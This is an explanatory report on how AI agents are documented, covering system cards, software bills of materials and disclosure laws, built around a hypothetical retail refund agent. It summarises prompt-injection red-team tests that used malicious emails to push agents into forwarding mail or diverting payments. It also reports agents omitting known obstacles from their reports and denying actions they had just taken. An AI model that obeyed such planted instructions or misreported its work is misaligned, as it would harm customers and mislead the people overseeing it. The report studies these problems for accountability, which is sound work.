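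The index measures public documentation, not how the products behave. The researchers did not test the 30 products, so a safeguard counts as documented even if it works badly. They recorded "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they had confirmed the absence. The 25 developers without published safety results may have run many tests and kept the results private. Unpublished tests are of little use to a buyer, but it would be wrong to conclude that 25 products are untested.

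The selection also excludes agents built for a single domain, so a finished refund agent would not qualify. Salesforce's Agentforce does qualify, because it is a platform on which a retailer could build such an agent. The researchers searched mainly in English and Mandarin. Their description of the fields includes user approvals, monitoring and emergency stops, but not work by the provider's own staff. A product could therefore have a full entry while contractors complete a third of its tasks. The figures stop at the end of 2025, and developers have released many agents and cards since then.

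### How HubSpot, OpenAI and a business share one agent

Some gaps exist because no single company has the missing information. Staufer and colleagues illustrate this with Breeze, a platform from the business software company HubSpot. A business sets up a Breeze agent by filling in fields in a prompt template, without writing code. Breeze selects the model automatically and supports only OpenAI's models. Agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without approval.

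At least three companies therefore shape what the agent does. OpenAI knows how it trained and tested the model. HubSpot knows the template and the harness but can't anticipate every use. The business knows its own customers and rules but can't inspect the model's behaviour. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see or control what the other contributes.

HubSpot's public information is mostly about compliance and data security. The company lists security certifications, names the software that filters the model's input and output, and reports that the firm PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, but does not publish the test's method or results. Even a full report would not show how often a Breeze agent emails the wrong customer, because a penetration test looks for ways to break into a system.

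The refund agent has the same problem if its provider uses another company's model. The table shows what each company would probably know.

| Part | Model developer | Agent's provider | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training, safety tests, built-in filters | The version in use and its own test results | Perhaps only the model's name |
| Harness | The requests that reach the model | Tools, retries, stopping rules | The settings it can change |
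| Retrieval | The passages that reach the model | The search method | The policy documents and their dates |
| Rules | Its own classifiers | Default limits and filters | The $100 limit |
| People | Its own safety reviewers | Its contractors | The clerk's hours and capacity |

A card from the model developer, the provider or the retailer alone would have large gaps. The provider is in the best position to write a complete one, since it deals with both of the others, but it needs the model developer to announce changes to filters and the retailer to report its settings. Safeguards on platforms for building agents are often optional modules, so a platform's card could truthfully list a filter that the retailer never switched on.

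### OpenAI's appendix on dots

A company that controls both the model and the harness can say much more. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents built on its GPT-6 Astra model. They run continuously, each with its own cloud computer and browser. They handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack, often passing parts of the work to other agents. The same day, OpenAI added an appendix about dots to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it had first published on 3 September.

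| Part | What the appendix contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness used in tests | Results for the same model in the dots harness and in the harness of OpenAI's Codex | The version of either harness and its rules for retrying and stopping |
| Match with the shipped product | A note that the product combines a time budget with a reasoning setting, and tests that vary each | A failure rate for the complete product in ordinary use |
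| Retrieval | Tests with malicious emails and with a broken search tool | How dots choose which records to read and what they keep between tasks |
| Rules and filters | A policy on when to ask the user, a second model that reviews risky commands, and the rates at which misuse filters block requests | The text of the policy |
| Model switching | The name of the main model | Which model the helper agents use, and whether flagged requests go to another model |
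| Human fallback | Users confirm some actions, and serious alerts page OpenAI's security team | How often either happens, and whether staff ever complete a task |

The tests found problems that a report on the model alone could easily have missed. Human testers, posing as colleagues or online services, tried to make dots reveal private information or take actions the user hadn't authorised. Early rounds exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI then rewrote the confirmation policy in the product's instructions, rather than changing GPT-6 Astra itself, and reported that the changes fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested.

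Another test had one agent work through a series of tasks. Each run had a first task, five or ten related tasks in between, and a last task. What the agent was allowed to do often changed between tasks, sometimes without the user announcing it. OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of the runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of the runs with ten. It found no severe violations. A test made of single, separate tasks cannot reveal this kind of carryover. A refund agent with a similar fault might take an exception the retailer granted to one customer and apply it to the next.

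Other results were similar in both harnesses. On a difficult set of office tasks, severe misbehaviour was slightly less common in dots, at 0.84%, than in Codex. The two versions also had different confirmation policies, and the dots harness gave its policy higher priority, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness. Filters blocked 87.5% of high-risk requests about cyberattacks in dots and 85% in the baseline configuration.

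In each of 100 runs of the email test, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 that another AI system had written to trick it into actions such as forwarding mail or diverting a payment. OpenAI recorded no successful attack among the 16,600 malicious emails. This is strong evidence that dots resist that type of attack, though a person with inside knowledge of a company might write a more convincing email. In the test of retrieval failures, the search tool was unavailable, and GPT-6 Astra failed to disclose this in 1.6% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the settings, compared with 77.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

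The appendix covers filters and approvals much better than it covers human work. The people it mentions are users who give permission and security staff who respond to alarms. If OpenAI also employed contractors to finish tasks, as Meta did in its test of Muse, a reader could not learn this from the appendix.

### The newest cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Much of it is organised by dangers that the model itself could pose, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development, followed by the safeguards against them. These subjects matter to governments and the public, but a retailer choosing a refund agent has other questions.

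One of the card's main findings does concern the retailer. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A refund agent built on either model might tell the retailer that it had handled a complaint but leave out that the payment had failed. The harness could catch this by comparing the agent's report with the payment record. The retailer therefore has good reason to ask the provider whether the harness does so, but it can't work out from this finding how often the finished agent will mislead it.

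Anthropic's recent system cards, like the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cover one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and version 5.2 followed in November. The launch page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives benchmark scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted and refers readers to the system card for the test methods. Scores with safeguards on are closer to what a customer will get than scores without them.

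OpenAI's test conditions vary within a single system card. For GPT-6 Astra, it left out the product's safeguards when testing the model with harmful requests and attempts to bypass its training. It tested the protections for users under 18 with those protections switched on. Readers therefore have to check the conditions of each test before comparing scores.

Anthropic's cards also describe model switching. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the model's *System Card* (2026). It replaced the description of a hidden restriction on AI development with a description of a safeguard that passes AI development requests to an Opus model, and recorded the change in a log at the front. The GPT-6 Astra card has a similar log, with six entries from its first month, including a correction to health scores from a wrongly configured test. Without these logs, someone who downloaded a card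 on launch day would not know that parts of it were out of date.

Switching to a fallback model still makes scores hard to compare. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, the test of long professional tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also reports OpenAI's remark that Fable 5.2's public leaderboard results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. OpenAI is a competitor and benefits from pointing this out, but the exclusion does change what the score measures. The score covers Fable 5.2 working alone, while a customer with one of those nine tasks would have received help from the fallback model.

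Launch announcements can also combine the effects of a model and its harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finished 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure reflects both the new model and an update to the Codex harness. A company that uses GPT-6 Astra in its own harness can't tell how much of the improvement it will get.

### Why developers report on the model

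Some of developers' reasons for concentrating on the model are good. OpenAI says it tests without the product's safeguards to make sure that the model's own behaviour is safe enough. This is sensible, since a filter can fail or be missing.

However, a model that passes such a test is not necessarily safer in a product. Suppose the refund agent's model resists 950 of 1,000 manipulative messages, and a filter catches 40 of the 50 that succeed. Only 10 get through, so the product does better than the model alone. But the filter may also block 30 of 1,000 honest complaints, and a search tool may supply last year's returns policy. A test of the bare model would reveal neither fault. The model's score can be a cautious estimate of how well the product handles attacks that filters are designed to stop, but not of failures that the other parts introduce.

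Anthropic gives a different reason: after testing Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, it wrote that Fable 5 would be similar because it has the same underlying model. That is plausible for general tendencies, and the similar results for GPT-6 Astra in dots and Codex support it. But it does not extend to behaviour that depends on filters, instructions or the length of the work. For example, the violation rate of dots more than doubled on a longer series of tasks with the same model.

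Before releasing GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff. The model received 42 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 66 for its predecessor. OpenAI cautioned that the results were mainly evidence about risks inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

Model developers can also argue, correctly, that they don't know what other companies will build with a model sold through an API. OpenAI can't test the kitchen goods retailer's returns policy, for example. But this is a weak excuse for a company's own products, because the developer controls the harness and can observe how people use it. The dots appendix came out on launch day, so a large developer, at least, can test a product and publish the results without delaying the release.

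Some information may help attackers, so OpenAI publishes only a summary of the safeguards for dots and keeps a more detailed report internal. The exact conditions that trigger a filter may well belong in the internal report, but knowing the harness's version number or the share of tasks that staff complete probably wouldn't help an attacker.

Probably the best argument for reporting on the model is that it avoids repeated testing. Almost all of the 30 products in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one thorough test of a model can serve many products. HubSpot would waste effort by repeating OpenAI's tests on biological weapons. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because planning, tools, memory and policies also affect safety. A provider could refer to the model developer's card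 for general risks and focus its own testing on what it added. For the refund agent, that means testing the policy search, payment limits, retries and hand-offs to the clerk.

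## What a software bill of materials records about an agent

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software in a format that other programs can process, whereas developers write system cards for people to read. Security teams already use SBOMs to look for known flaws. For the refund agent, an SBOM could record the model, the code and the data connections in detail, but much less about the refund limit and the clerk.

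### Finding a flawed component

Most software contains code from other companies and from volunteers. The refund agent might send payments through a library, a package of ready-made code, and that library might use a second one to read data. If someone discovers that version 1.8.0 of the second library exposes customer records, the retailer needs to know whether its agent contains that version. With an SBOM, the retailer can search a list instead of waiting for the provider to answer.

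This is what the entry for the payment library might look like, with invented names:

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Example Payments Ltd | Shows whom to contact about a flaw |
| Name and version | examplepay 2.4.1 | Distinguishes affected releases from safe ones |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/examplepay@2.4.1 | Lets a program look up the library in a database of flaws |
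| Hash | SHA-256, 7b1e…c904 | A fingerprint of the file, which changes if the file does |
| Dependency | Includes examplejson 1.8.0 | Leads to the next component |

A security tool compares each entry with published warnings. It finds none for examplepay, then follows its dependency to examplejson 1.8.0 and reports a match. An average product contains about 150 third-party components, according to *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026), so checking them by hand is impractical.

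A match does not prove that the product is at risk. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of the flaws in listed components are not exploitable in the finished product, and give this as a leading reason why users don't ask for SBOMs. If the refund agent uses examplejson only to read its own settings, an attacker may have no way to reach the flaw. The provider can then issue a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a flaw affects a particular product.

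### The 2026 minimum elements

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* describes what every SBOM should contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies from the United States and 13 other countries. It replaces a 2021 US government list and creates no new requirements, although some laws separately require SBOMs.

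The document defines 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date, version and digital signature. The other eight record each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. The hash and licence fields are new.

"Producer" replaces "supplier", which was ambiguous when one company made a component and another distributed it. In one example, OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer of the model Qwen-7B and Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, as the supplier.

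Under the 2021 list, an SBOM needed to include only top-level components. It should now also include the components within them, at every level. A retailer that searches an SBOM for examplejson and finds nothing can rule it out only if the SBOM is complete. Authors should also issue a new SBOM with each version of the software, correct errors promptly, and state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. They may omit non-code files, but may include configuration files that matter for security.

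The refund agent is both a cloud service and an AI system, and CISA acknowledges that each may need more than the minimum. Cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the company that makes the software and the company that operates it. If the agent changed as often as the coding harness OpenCode, the retailer would receive 18 SBOMs a week. CISA suggests that an API could supply snapshots instead. For AI, CISA says that model cards and data cards may be useful, but it adds no AI fields and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7 countries.

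### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released that guidance, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries published it with the European Commission. The elements are voluntary and add to an ordinary SBOM instead of replacing it.

There are 50 elements in seven clusters. The last column of the table shows what the refund agent's provider might enter.

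| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself | Provider's name, SBOM version 1.3, generated after the build on 1 December |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, data use, purpose | Refund agent 4.2, for online retail; customer messages go through a filter to the model |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, training, limitations, licence | Name and version of each model; hash unknown; link to the developer's system card |
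| Datasets | 10 | Content, origin, sensitivity and licence of data for training or testing | Training data unknown; 1,000 past refund requests for testing, with personal details |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware that the system needs to run | examplepay 2.4.1, examplejson 1.8.0, Python; no hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Security controls, certifications, contact policy, known flaws | Filter against prompt injection; link to a page of known flaws |
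| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack and operating condition | Filter stops 40 of 50 test attacks; service available 99.9% of the time |

The model's hash is unknown because the provider reaches the model through an API and never receives the file. The guidance tells authors to record the hash as unknown in such cases. Without it, the provider cannot use a hash to detect that the developer has changed the model.

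The performance indicators measure the computer system, such as its uptime, response delay and the number of requests it can handle. The service could be available 99.9% of the time even if refund requests tripled and customers waited two weeks for the clerk.

The group considered adding an element for a system's level of decision-making or autonomy. It recognised that this could help people judge how much damage a compromised system might do, especially as agents develop, but decided "to not explicitly call it out as a separate element". It noted that jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements, and said that an SBOM for AI might include it in the future.

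Leaving it out avoids the hard problem of defining it, since even the five-level scale by Feng and colleagues doesn't cover the provider's own staff. But the omission also makes the SBOM less useful for security. If an attacker takes control of the refund agent with a hidden instruction, the loss depends on how much the agent can pay out before a rule or a person stops it. The retailer needs to know that amount to decide which flaws to fix first.

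### Where the refund agent's parts fit

The next table shows whether a software bill of materials has a place for each part of the agent. "Arguable" means that a provider could reasonably put the part under an existing element, but no element clearly requires it.

| Part | Closest G7 element | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main model and any fallback model | The Models cluster | Covered |
| Libraries and harness code | System components; infrastructure software | Covered |
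| Connections to the order database and payment service | System data flow | Covered |
| Input and output filters | Security controls, which list such filters as an example | Covered |
| Returns policy that the agent searches | System components include databases, but no element asks for the policy's date | Arguable |
| System prompt | It could count as another component | Arguable |
| $100 refund limit | It could count as a security control, though the examples concern cyberattacks and data protection | Arguable |
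| Retry logic | The harness code has an entry, but its rules for retrying do not | Absent |
| Hand-off trigger | Data flow could show the clerk's queue, but not what sends a case there | Absent |
| Clerk and contractors | None | Absent |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Under the guidance, the system-level cluster captures the "inner workings" of a system, so a provider willing to disclose more might describe its retry logic there. Several elements also accept a link to documentation, which could cover anything, including the clerk's hours.

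This flexibility makes SBOMs hard to compare. Two providers could sell identical refund agents and both follow the guidance, while one lists the refund limit as a security control and the other leaves it out. A retailer that compared the two SBOMs might conclude that only the first agent has a limit.

A missing field is also harder to notice than an empty one. If the entry for the model's hash is "unknown", the retailer can see the gap and ask about it. But an SBOM has no field for staff, so even a complete and accurate one would not show the retailer that people finish 150 of every 1,000 requests.

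### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express

The G7 guidance describes what to record but does not prescribe a file format. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX from the software security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. If a format has a standard field for a fact, a retailer's tools can automatically find that fact and compare it across products.

Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines CycloneDX 1.7. A component can be a program, a model, source code or a configuration. External services have their own entries, which can include an address, login requirements, and the kinds of data that flow in each direction. The refund agent's connection to the payment service fits this format well because the order number and amount go out and a confirmation comes back. A provider can mark parts of the bill of materials as complete, incomplete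 or unknown. The standard defines no way to enforce accuracy, so a provider can mark an incomplete list as complete.

Prompts fit less well in a software bill of materials. The CycloneDX guide recommends listing prompt templates as components. A template can be little more than the format in which software passes a conversation to the model, so listing one does not disclose the system prompt. A provider could list its system prompt file as a configuration, with a version and a hash. The retailer would see that the prompt had changed between two releases, but not that the new version includes an instruction to offer store credit before cash.

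CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy*, the official list of extra labels for AI, reserves a category for prompts but defines no labels in it, and it has no labels for agents or their tools. It requires the chat template label to be "true" or "false", but the guide's example uses the name of a format, ChatML, so a program that follows the taxonomy strictly might reject that example.

Providers can invent their own labels. One might write "refund-limit: 100" and another "max-payout: 100". A person would understand that these mean the same thing, but a tool would treat them as different fields, which defeats much of the purpose of a shared format.

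OWASP is working on an agent bill of materials. Its draft, *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, contains a sample entry for an agent that summarises financial information. The entry lists the agent's version, its model and the system that stores its memory. It also lists two tools as separate components: a web search with read-only access and a three-second time limit, and a program that runs Python code in a sandbox. A dependency list connects the agent to both tools. The sample does not include a system prompt, retry rules or a step that requires human approval. The model appears only as a text label on the agent, so a program that searches for model components could overlook it.

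The SPDX (2024) specification, version 3.0.1, also covers AI models and datasets alongside software packages and individual files, so a provider could list a system prompt as a file and a locally installed tool as a package. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, nd-crane's online guide to the format, shows that the entry for an AI system has an optional field called "autonomyType". The G7 group decided against such an element. The SPDX field records only whether autonomy is present, so the refund agent would get the same value with a $100 limit as with no limit.

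The next version, SPDX 3.1, adds sections for online services and business operations. SPDX (2026) released a candidate for testing in January and warned that features could still change. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), a slide deck by a co-chair of the group responsible for the AI section, lists agent security only in the plans for a second candidate. SPDX had not announced a final release in its news up to early September.

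### Why the same parts can behave differently

A software bill of materials works well for ordinary security flaws because each one belongs to a particular version of a component. Every copy of examplejson 1.8.0 contains the same flaw, even if only some products are exposed to it. But when an agent wrongly issues a refund, often no single component is at fault. The model, the search tool and the payment library may all work as intended, while an unclear sentence in the system prompt leads the agent to treat a short cord as damage.

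Suppose two retailers buy version 4.2 of the refund agent. The first keeps the $100 limit and never retries a payment automatically. The second raises the limit to $1,000 and allows three retries. The second retailer is more likely to pay a customer twice, and each mistake can cost it ten times as much. Both use the same models, libraries and services, so their lists of parts would be identical.

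Including the configuration files would help a little, because their differing hashes would show that the two products have different settings. To tell which settings are riskier, the retailer needs the values themselves and a description of what they do.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, even with identical settings. Describing that variation requires tests and failure rates, which an inventory cannot provide.

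CycloneDX has a section for processes, called formulation, which breaks a workflow into tasks and steps. It is meant to document how someone built or deployed a component, and its guide uses it to describe how a developer trained a model. A provider could use formulation to record how it assembled the refund agent, but not how the agent handles a refund request for a cracked kettle.

It makes sense to keep SBOMs narrow because programs can quickly check a version number against a database but can't look up whether a retry rule is sensible. A longer form would also take more work to complete and might discourage providers from publishing anything. These reasons are strongest for behaviour that takes paragraphs to explain. They are weaker for a refund limit or the number of cases staff can handle in a week, since a standard field could hold either number.

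### Tools that an agent finds after the build

A provider usually generates an SBOM when it builds a release. An agent can choose its tools later, sometimes from an online catalogue that another company runs. The following sequence shows how this can mislead a retailer:

1. On Monday, the provider builds the refund agent. Its SBOM lists the order database, the payment service and a catalogue of delivery tools.
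2. On Wednesday, the company that runs the catalogue adds a tool for filing claims with couriers.
3. On Thursday, a customer reports a cracked kettle. The agent searches the catalogue, picks the new tool and sends it her name and address.
4. On Friday, the tool's maker announces a flaw that exposed personal data. The retailer searches its SBOM, finds no mention of the tool and concludes that its customers are safe.

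Every entry in the SBOM was correct on Monday. The retailer inferred that a flaw in an unlisted component did not affect the product, an inference that CISA says a complete SBOM should support. That inference is unsafe for an agent that chooses tools at run time, unless the provider restricts the agent to a fixed list.

Even when an agent's list of tools is fixed, another company that hosts one of them can replace the code at any time without changing the tool's name or address. The SBOM would still list the right tool, but the version and hash could be wrong.

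### Adding records of what ran

Radanliev and colleagues propose extending CycloneDX and SPDX with records made while the software runs. One module of their system reconstructs the environment in which the software started, and a second tracks which components the software actually loads and how these change. The third combines this evidence with security warnings to assess whether a flaw is exploitable in that environment. The new fields record the state of the environment, a timeline of dependencies, and the reasons for each assessment.

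These modules, which the paper calls agents, follow fixed policies and do not learn. Radanliev and colleagues report that the system captured run-time dependencies better than three existing tools for recording and reproducing computations, and added little computing time. They tested it in controlled environments for data analysis, where the same program should give the same result each time. A customer-service agent that talks to outside companies is harder to monitor, so the results may not apply to it.

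Version 2.0 of OWASP CycloneDX will separate an agent's declared behaviour from its observed behaviour. The declaration covers what the agent may do, which tools it may call, and where a person must approve an action. The observation records what the delivered system does. The release is planned for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

The declaration could give the refund agent's approval rule a standard place. Comparing the declaration with the observations could also expose faults. If the declared rule requires a clerk to approve every refund above $100, but the record contains three $400 refunds without an approval, the retailer would know to investigate whether the rule failed or the record is incomplete.

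The table compares what a retailer could learn from each kind of record.

| Question | SBOM from the build | Run-time record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the release include examplejson 1.8.0? | Yes | Yes, if the software loaded it |
| Did the agent use the courier tool on Thursday? | No | Yes |
| Which libraries does the courier tool contain? | No | Only if the tool's maker supplies its own SBOM |
| Did a clerk complete the refund? | No | Only if the staff's software logs it |
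| How will the agent treat an unusual complaint? | No | No, though past cases may give a hint |

A run-time record would have corrected the retailer's mistake on Friday, but only after the agent had sent out the customer's details, so it cannot replace a limit on which tools the agent may use. It also covers only the events the monitoring software can detect. If a contractor reads a case on one screen and types the answer into another, the record may show an ordinary software action.

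Which part of the product writes the record also matters. According to CycloneDX, an agent can produce the record of observed behaviour when it delivers a piece of work, so that a test suite or an independent assessor can check it. That check is needed because Huyut's bank agents sometimes denied actions they had just taken. The harness is a better source because it can log each tool call without relying on the model's account. For the courier claim, it could store the tool's name and version, the data it sent and the time of the call, so that the retailer could find out on Friday which customers to warn.

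## Laws that require documentation or notice

A provider can log every tool call its agent makes without showing the log to anyone. Several laws in the European Union and the United States now require companies to document or disclose some of this information.

Suppose the kitchen goods retailer sells in both places and buys a second agent from the same provider. The new agent reads a customer's order history and bank statements and decides whether she may pay for the $400 espresso machine in instalments. The law treats this agent very differently from the refund agent, even if the two share a model and a harness.

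| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | About what | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities | The whole system and its tests | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Accuracy, limits, human oversight | The same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of an AI system that deals with people | Those people | That it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
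| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Authorities, and companies that build on the model | The model | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of software or a device | Authorities, on request | Software components | 11 December 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisation that determines how personal data are used | The people the data describe | Recipients of the data; significant automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
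| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to mislead people into a purchase or a vote | People online in California | That it is a bot | 1 July 2019 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Business that uses them for significant decisions | Consumers | How the technology works and how to opt out | 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The public and a state office | The model and its catastrophic risks | 1 January 2026 |
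| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | The public and a state office | The model and its catastrophic risks | 1 January 2027 |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's most detailed documentation duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these systems are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts and many medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions or judging whether a person can repay credit. Annex III covers the instalment agent but not the refund agent, because it has no entry for refunds.

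The duties for listed purposes were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts this delay first among the changes companies should prioritise. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Agent harnesses can change several times a week, so providers and authorities may well disagree about which changes are significant.

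Four groups receive different information about a high-risk system with a listed purpose:

| Recipient | What the Act provides | What the recipient learns about the instalment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Software versions, architecture, general logic, main design choices, outside models and tools, test reports, oversight measures |
| Deployer | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, required input data, oversight measures, maintenance, how to collect logs |
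| Person affected | A notice from the deployer, and an explanation on request if a decision seriously affects her | That a high-risk system was involved, and what role it had in the decision |
| General public | An entry in an EU database | Purpose, a short description of the data and operating logic, and usually the instructions for use |

Annex IV covers much more than the model. The provider has to describe how its software components work together, which would include the harness, and explain its main design choices, which should include any coded limit on credit. It has to finish this file before the agent goes on sale and keep it up to date, but neither the retailer nor its customers have a right to read it.

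The provider's instructions to the retailer are less detailed, but they must describe circumstances in which the agent may become inaccurate or cause harm. For example, a provider that knows the agent misreads bank statements from joint accounts has to tell the retailer.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The retailer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

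These provisions cover people who supervise the software, but they do not clearly cover people who do its work. If contractors read every bank statement that the model has trouble reading, the provider could mention them in its description of the system's architecture, but Annex IV has no entry for the number of cases that staff complete. The customer's right to an explanation comes closer to requiring disclosure, since an honest account of the AI's role should reveal that a contractor read her statement. However, this right applies only if she asks for an explanation and the decision is serious enough.

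### Whether a general consumer agent counts as high-risk

Whether an agent is high-risk under the Act depends mainly on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. An agent that books haircuts, sorts email and compares kettles has no purpose on the list of high-risk uses. Filling in a loan application for its user doesn't make it high-risk either, because the bank's system, not the agent, assesses whether the user can repay.

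The answer changes if a café owner asks the same agent to rank 40 job applicants, since Annex III covers the selection of applicants. Under Article 25, a business that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so the café owner would have to write technical documentation for a harness she cannot inspect. The original provider normally has to give her information and technical access, but not if it has clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. She could then have to write the documentation without that help.

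A provider that advertises its agent as good at screening job applicants could not easily rely on such a sentence. The answer is less clear for a product advertised as able to do "anything you can do on a computer". That description includes ranking applicants, but also almost everything else, and the Act does not state how specific a purpose has to be.

A system with a listed purpose is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider must document why it considers the system exempt. Systems that profile people do not qualify, so the exemption would not cover the instalment agent, which evaluates each customer's finances.

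Most consumer agents therefore probably fall outside Articles 11, 13 and 14. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model still has duties under Article 53. It must keep documentation of the model that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The refund agent's provider can therefore learn about the model, but these duties don't give the retailer any information about the provider's retry rules or clerks.

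### A component list that authorities can request

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a common machine-readable format. They must include it in their technical files and supply it to an authority that gives reasons for requesting it. They don't have to publish it or send it to customers.

The EU law requires the SBOM to cover at least the top-level components. For the refund agent, the provider could list the payment library examplepay and leave out examplejson, the flawed library inside it. CISA's voluntary 2026 guidance in the US recommends including components at every level, so an SBOM that satisfies the EU law could still fall short of that guidance.

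The Act also may not apply to the refund agent. It covers software and devices sold as products, and any remote processing that a product needs to work and that the manufacturer is responsible for. It would normally cover an agent that customers download as an app, along with much of the cloud software behind it. It probably would not cover a service that runs only in the provider's cloud and appears as a chat window on the retailer's website.

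The Act's reporting rules took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, starting with a warning to authorities within 24 hours, and must also inform affected users. A retailer whose agent falls under the Act may therefore learn of an attack on a component without seeing the list of components.

### When software must identify itself

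Article 50(1) covers far more agents than the high-risk rules. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of older systems more time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in its summary *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this delay does not apply to the Article 50(1) notice.

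The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission expects this to work. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the software an "assistant" or stating that a website uses AI. In riskier settings, which the Commission says include complaints handling, the software will probably have to repeat the notice. The refund agent must also say that it is AI if the customer asks whether she is talking to a person.

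The only general exception is for cases where people are obviously dealing with an AI, and the Commission reads it narrowly. An average member of the likely audience must have almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers can qualify, but a help-desk chatbot on a public website does not.

The Commission also expects agents that contact other people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the refund agent emails a courier's dispatcher for delivery records, the email should identify the sender as an AI acting for the retailer. A provider that cannot predict when its agent will interact with a person should build it to identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied had no documented practice of identifying themselves by default, so many providers probably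 had to change their products or at least their documentation.

The table applies the guidelines to different ways of handling the cracked kettle.

| Who or what does the work | Notice required by Article 50(1) |
|---|---|
| The model writes to the customer | She is dealing with an AI |
| A simple rule-based program, with no AI, sends a scripted reply | None |
| The clerk uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it | None |
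| The model writes to the courier's dispatcher | The dispatcher is dealing with an AI that acts for the retailer |
| A contractor approves the refund unseen, and the model writes the note | She is dealing with an AI; nothing about the contractor |
| A contractor phones the courier in place of the agent | None |

The second row shows that even the notice about machines has a gap. A customer may mistake a scripted reply for a clerk's message, but Article 50 covers only AI systems, and the Commission excludes simple automatic replies. The third row is sensible because the clerk takes over the conversation, but it depends on how carefully the clerk reads. The Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid giving notice.

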